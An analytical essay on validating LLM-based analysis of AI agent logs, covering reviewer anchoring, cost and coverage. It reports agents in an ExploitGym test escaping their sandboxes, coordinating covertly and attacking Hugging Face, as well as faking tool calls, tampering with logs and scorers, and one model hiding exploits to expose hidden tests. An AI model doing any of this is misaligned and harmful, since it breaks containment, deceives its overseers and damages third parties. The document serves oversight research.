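Some researchers object to automated coding however accurate it becomes. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is a statement by 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. It concerns reflexive analysis, in which researchers interpret material from their own position and examine how that position affects what they see. The signatories argue that this method requires a subjective human researcher, so a language model can't be used for it. They also object on social and environmental justice grounds.

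Glessmer (2026) quotes an earlier article in which Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, two of the statement's authors, reject the idea that reflexive coding can be accurate, because it is always an interpretation. On this view, a kappa of 0.9 between a model and a person would not be evidence that the model codes well, since reflexive researchers don't expect even two people to produce the same codes.

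Several replies accept the concerns but reject the ban. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the worries about meaning, bias and environmental harm, and proposes distinguishing analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Positions* that complete rejection misunderstands current practice and could prevent methods from developing. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* argues more narrowly that generative AI isn't one method. It includes open models that researchers can run and configure themselves, so a single verdict may not suit every form of it.

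De Paoli would test whether a system can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's, rather than ask whether machines can understand. This test is useful for anyone who wants a result, but it doesn't answer the statement's central claim. If the researcher's own reflection is part of the method, an analysis done without it uses a different method, even if the result is similar. De Paoli makes a stronger point when he notes that parts of the statement go beyond reflexive research and treat all qualitative research as something only humans should do.

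The objection has little force against a code like "outdated source". Two people who disagree can check the log to see whether the agent opened the old policy and acted on it. They can also replay the run with the current policy. A model may apply the code wrongly, but this is an ordinary error that people can find and measure.

This objection is stronger against codes such as "wrong strategy" or "poor communication", which depend on what the coder thinks a competent agent would have done. It applies most to the choice of codes. If an agent correctly applies a harsh refund policy, the shop may see a success and the customer a failure, and nobody can tell from the log which view the codebook should reflect. People who know the system and its users should make that decision openly, even if a model then applies the codes. The environmental objection applies to every type of code, although coding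 a random sample instead of every log reduces the computation.

### Reviewers who see the model's label first

Human review is the usual safeguard against these errors, but seeing the model's label and explanation first can weaken it. Reviewers then tend to look for evidence that fits the label, and may accept one they would not have chosen independently. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

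Atla's figures show why this is hard to detect. Its reviewers saw the model's flags before giving their verdicts, and they accepted 88.5% of the locations but only 64.3% of the critiques. They clearly weren't approving everything, but they may have accepted some locations they wouldn't have marked themselves. Atla had no separate group of reviewers label the same runs without seeing the model's output, so the figures measure how often reviewers accepted the flags, which may be higher than how often people would have raised them independently.

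An invented example shows how anchoring makes a coder look better. A coder flags 40 of 200 runs, and 25 of those flags are right. It also misses ten real failures. Blind reviewers would find a precision of 62.5% and a recall of 71%. Now suppose that reviewers who see the labels accept five of the 15 false flags and overlook four of the ten misses:

| | Blind reviewers | Reviewers who see the labels |
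|---|---|---|
| Flags accepted | 25 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Misses found | 10 | 6 |
| Precision | 62.5% | 75% |
| Recall | 71% | 83% |

The coder's labels are identical in both columns. Any correction based on the anchored labels would also be too small, because anchoring shifts the human labels towards the coder's.

Blind labelling prevents this, but it takes longer because reviewers have to read the log instead of checking a suggested passage. They may also miss something in a long log that the model noticed. A good compromise is to have reviewers record their own label first, then show them the model's label and evidence and let them revise. The analyst keeps both labels and uses the original to measure the model's accuracy. The revised label is usually better for deciding what to repair.

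If there isn't time to review every run without seeing the model's label, the analyst can hide the label on a random half of them. Suppose reviewers agree with the model on 80% of the runs where its label was hidden and 92% of those where it was visible. The 12-point difference is the effect of seeing the label. Part of it may come from useful evidence that the model found, so a second person should review some of the runs from the visible half without the label before anyone attributes the whole difference to anchoring.

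## How automated analysis compares with reading logs by hand

An LLM's errors in labelling logs matter less if people reading the same logs make just as many. A fair test would give the same logs to a model and to two people working independently, then compare their accuracy, hours and cost. Most of the available evidence covers only one or two of these measures. Dubois and colleagues write that much of what researchers know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and call for rigorous studies of which methods work best under which conditions.

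### Agreement with experts and among experts

Kirgis and colleagues' check of τ-Bench Airline comes close to a direct comparison, because another team of people and two models judged the same 50 tasks. The researchers had found exactly half of the tasks to be flawed, so any other reader would agree with them on 50% by chance. This makes kappa easy to calculate:

| Reader | Verdicts that matched the researchers' | Kappa |
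|---|---|---|
| Team at Amazon | 41 of 50 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 of 50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 50 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 matched the researchers on 36 of the 50 tasks, flagging 23 flawed ones and leaving 13 sound ones unflagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the researchers about as often as the second human team did. But with only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the Amazon team's 82% runs from 69% to 90%, which includes both models' results. The work also suited a model because the model could compare each answer key with a written policy.

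Models do less well at naming the type of failure. For MAST, kappa was 0.88 between people and 0.77 between people and a model, and in Shi and colleagues' study the two figures were 0.66 and 0.51. The real gap in that study may be wider, because if the two annotators produced the final labels together, each would probably agree with those labels more often than with the other annotator.

Scores for finding the step that caused a failure are harder to compare because experts often blame different steps for the same failure, as MP-Bench showed.

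### Hours and money

Barke and colleagues spent about 22 minutes annotating each failed run, while the judge they tested without AgentRx's checks cost $0.05 per run. At those rates, 1,000 failed runs would take 367 hours to annotate by hand or cost $50 to analyse with the model. But people still have to label some runs to validate the model. Labelling 200 would take 73 hours and cost about $3,700 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, which is nearly all the cost of the automated analysis.

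Validation takes about as long for 10,000 runs as for 1,000, so automation saves the most time on large collections:

| Failed runs | Hours to read every run | Hours to validate a model on 200 runs | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73 | 73 | None |
| 1,000 | 367 | 73 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 3,667 | 73 | 98% |

Even with 1,000 runs, an analyst who only wants to know how common a failure is could label just a random 200 by hand. In the earlier example, adding a model's labels gave at best the precision of about 335 human labels. A model is more useful when the analyst needs a label on every run, for instance to find all the runs that a repair should fix.

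### What engineers needed from automated reports

An automated postmortem saves time only if somebody can use it. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) studied this at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network devices, in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*. The logs came from the devices and their test equipment, not from AI agents, but the task was similar because engineers had to search several long records to find out why a test had failed overnight.

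The researchers built two systems with GPT-5.4. In one, a single agent retrieved the data and wrote the report. In the other, a coordinating agent divided the work among four specialised agents. With Westermo's experts, the researchers selected four real failures, used two to develop the prompts and kept two for the evaluation. Six practitioners rated one report from each system on each of those two failures, then discussed the reports for about 80 minutes. Each system also analysed each of the two failures 30 times, which produced 120 reports.

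The practitioners rated the single agent's report higher for one failure and the multi-agent system's report higher for the other. Most noticed no systematic difference between the two. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report and cost 0.75 Swedish kronor (less than ten US cents). The multi-agent system took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much.

To measure consistency, Jansson and colleagues had a language model group the 30 reports on a failure by their conclusion, then divided the size of the largest group by 30. If 24 reports blamed the same timeout, consistency would be 80%. The single agent was more consistent on both failures. However, no person checked the grouping, and a system can repeat a wrong conclusion.

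The study can't show that either system was faster or more accurate than an engineer, because nobody had timed engineers doing the same analysis by hand or independently established what caused the two failures. It is more informative about what the engineers wanted from the reports before they would rely on them.

The engineers valued the reports' evidence section most, because it led them to relevant log entries even when they rejected the diagnosis. Some reports gave the wrong time for an entry, which made it hard to find, so the engineers wanted direct links to the log. They also wanted the reports inside their existing test software, with the most important information first and the long reasoning hidden. Several other requests concerned the diagnosis, such as stating whether the fault was in the test framework or the device.

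The engineers found the confidence ratings hard to interpret because nobody had calibrated them. A "high" rating is useful only if someone has measured how often diagnoses with that rating are correct.

The practitioners also worried about plausible mistakes. If a report mistakenly describes part of a log as normal, an engineer may never look there, and a wrong diagnosis may keep influencing the investigation after the engineer has put the report aside. They expected the reports to help most with unfamiliar failures and less experienced colleagues, but those are also the cases where a reader is least likely to notice a wrong diagnosis.

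### Coverage and unexpected failures

The clearest advantage of automated analysis is that it can cover every log. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes the AI Security Institute's review of 6,390 logs, in which one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Two agents made tool calls less than half as often as their instructions required.

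There is no human baseline, but people would probably have noticed problems this common by reading a small random sample of logs. A program can also count tool calls and detector messages without a language model. Having a model read every log matters more for rare failures that nobody can describe in advance.

Transluce reports that an analyst using Docent found GPT-4o writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task. Nobody would have thought to search for that phrase. Someone reading logs by hand would have spotted it immediately, but only if they had happened to open that log. Transluce doesn't compare Docent's discoveries with those of people reading the same logs.

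The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, recorded unexpected obstacles that agents met. Dubois and colleagues cite one example, an agent that got stuck on a CAPTCHA, which is a test that websites use to block automated visitors. They also recommend the project as an example of how to validate automated log analysis with human readers.

Some unexpected behaviour occurs in runs that pass, so an analyst who reads only failed runs will miss it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. A reader who doesn't know the task's rules may mistake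 cheating for a clever solution. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a cheating rate from one setup may not apply to another.

An analyst can look for such behaviour with several methods at once. METR combined three in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, and Dubois and colleagues recommend this approach because disagreements between methods show which logs a person should read. The overlap between two methods also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both of them missed. Suppose a text search finds 40 real cases and a model finds 60, including 30 that the search also found. The search found half of the model's cases, so if it found half of all cases, the total is

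$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times60}{30}=80$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each method found and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the two methods found 70 cases, so about ten are missing. The estimate is usually too low, because an obvious case is easy for both methods to find and a subtle one is hard for both.

Logs with known labels provide a more direct test. METR's MALT dataset, also from 2025, contains examples of behaviour that undermines evaluations. The researchers prompted the model to misbehave in some examples, while the behaviour arose naturally in others. Dubois and colleagues relied on this work in deciding to label 25% of their own logs for validation. As with planted failures, a detector's score on the prompted examples may overstate how well it detects natural misbehaviour.

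### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

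The investigators had about 1,300 logs, often many millions of tokens long. If the average were only 2 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them all once. A model working at the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, could read them in about seven minutes. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per log.

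GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It searched all the logs separately for each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to delete messages. For each relevant entry, it wrote an explanation and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Analysis agents built on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up parts of the logs and wrote reports. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by project.

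The three investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected passages from many logs. Analysis agents chose most of these passages, but the investigators also read some at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. The analysis agents covered all the logs and wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in the time available. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

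The best check in the investigation tested whether any logs were missing. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so logs by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search the logs for the agent that wrote each one. It found the logs for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later found six in a more detailed search, so the analysis agent had missed half of the matches. A larger OpenAI check indicated that the logs contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

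OpenAI then searched for the exact name of the message board's storage location and supplied 1,196 logs, some of which the investigators already had. For 93 of 100 random messages, an analysis agent found the action in the combined set that wrote the message, and for another six it found the likely author. The 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 is about 95% to almost 100%. This is good evidence because a person can verify a match by looking at the tool call that wrote the message. Many logs still lacked some of the agent's actions, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

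They also tested the times they had reconstructed for individual actions. They hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from those around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. This test was fairly easy because most known times are close to others. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times, and the reconstructed times were within a few minutes of them.

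The labels for the agents' behaviour had weaker checks, and the methodology appendix gives no precision or recall for the sweeps. An early sweep for deception missed agents that had faked their own tool calls. The investigators found this in a follow-up analysis and added a sweep for tampering, which led them to 96 logs with clear evidence of faked calls. That search also missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

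The estimates also depended on how a category was worded. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their logs. Looser definitions, some of which also included tampering with the scorer, gave estimates of around 50%.

Faked tool calls are a problem for human readers as well as models. An agent could appear to run one command while running another, so the usual advice to trust tool outputs over the agent's own account no longer holds. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests like this, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. To detect those, an analyst needs records that the agent can't alter.

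GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent, using the same model, review the case. It made the account worse by suggesting that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

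About 5% of the agents in the attack were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analysed the logs. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed. A second analysis by another company's model would have been useful, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules had allowed it.

The investigators believe that a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure and inventing differences between two sets of logs. They didn't test this by having people analyse a sample independently. They also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation by hand in the time they had, which is surely right.

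OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident. The company brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and its analysis drew on the work by METR and Redwood. Some of the strongest evidence came from outside the agents' logs. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

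The report also describes a case in which people found unexpected behaviour but underestimated how serious it was. On 27 June, before the attack, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

### Who should read what

Text search is enough when software produced the text and its wording is fixed, as with "command not found", an exact file name or the message that a run has reached its token limit. Exact matching worked well in the two sets of Hugging Face logs, where a search for one storage location found nearly all of the intrusion activity and a search for assorted signs of the intrusion missed most of it. Text search works badly when a model chose the words, as Dubois and colleagues found with refusals. It can also produce many false alarms.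 Wijk and colleagues used text patterns to look for messages from traps that agents had set for the scorer, and they expect most of the 351 matches to be wrong.

For other questions, the choice depends on how visible the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do:

| Material | First reader | What a person should read |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error messages, file names and limits | Text search | A few matches and a few random logs without a match |
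| Logs from a new agent or benchmark | Person | 20 to 30 logs in full, if they are short enough |
| A failure type with visible evidence, such as "outdated source" | Model, on every run | A random sample, without seeing the model's labels |
| Runs on which two methods disagree | Person | The whole log, or the disputed passages and their context |
| Possible deception or serious harm | Model, to find candidates | The whole log if possible, and records from outside it |
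| Logs too long for anyone to read | Model | The passages it cites, and others that a program selects at random |

The random passages in the last row are important because people who read only what a model selects can check whether its examples are real, but can't tell whether those examples are typical or what the model missed.

Suppose a team has 1,000 failed runs and 100 hours to read them. At 22 minutes per run, it can read about 270. It might spend 11 hours reading 30 varied runs to draft the codebook, then 73 hours labelling a random 200 of the others to validate the model. That leaves 16 hours for about 40 runs on which the methods disagree or a mistake would have serious consequences.

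Most readers of a published analysis will never see the logs, so they need enough information to judge the work. The analyst should disclose:

- how they selected the logs, how many they excluded and what may be missing;
- the model versions, prompts and codebook, including any versions they tried and dropped;
- how much people read, who chose it and whether they saw the model's answers first;
- the numbers of correct flags, false flags and misses for each code and each agent;
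- every search they ran, including those with results that nobody had time to read;
- the errors they found in the model's work, and how they found them;
- who paid for the analysis and who could remove material from it.

Wijk and colleagues disclose much of this, including the sweeps they barely used, the mistakes they caught late, the free credits and OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. Their most important omission is how accurate the sweeps were. They could have estimated this by labelling a random sample of passages without seeing the model's answers, although the labellers would have needed to read a lot of surrounding context. When the logs are confidential, an analyst can still publish a few dozen redacted passages with the human and model labels, so that others can apply the codebook and compare their results.
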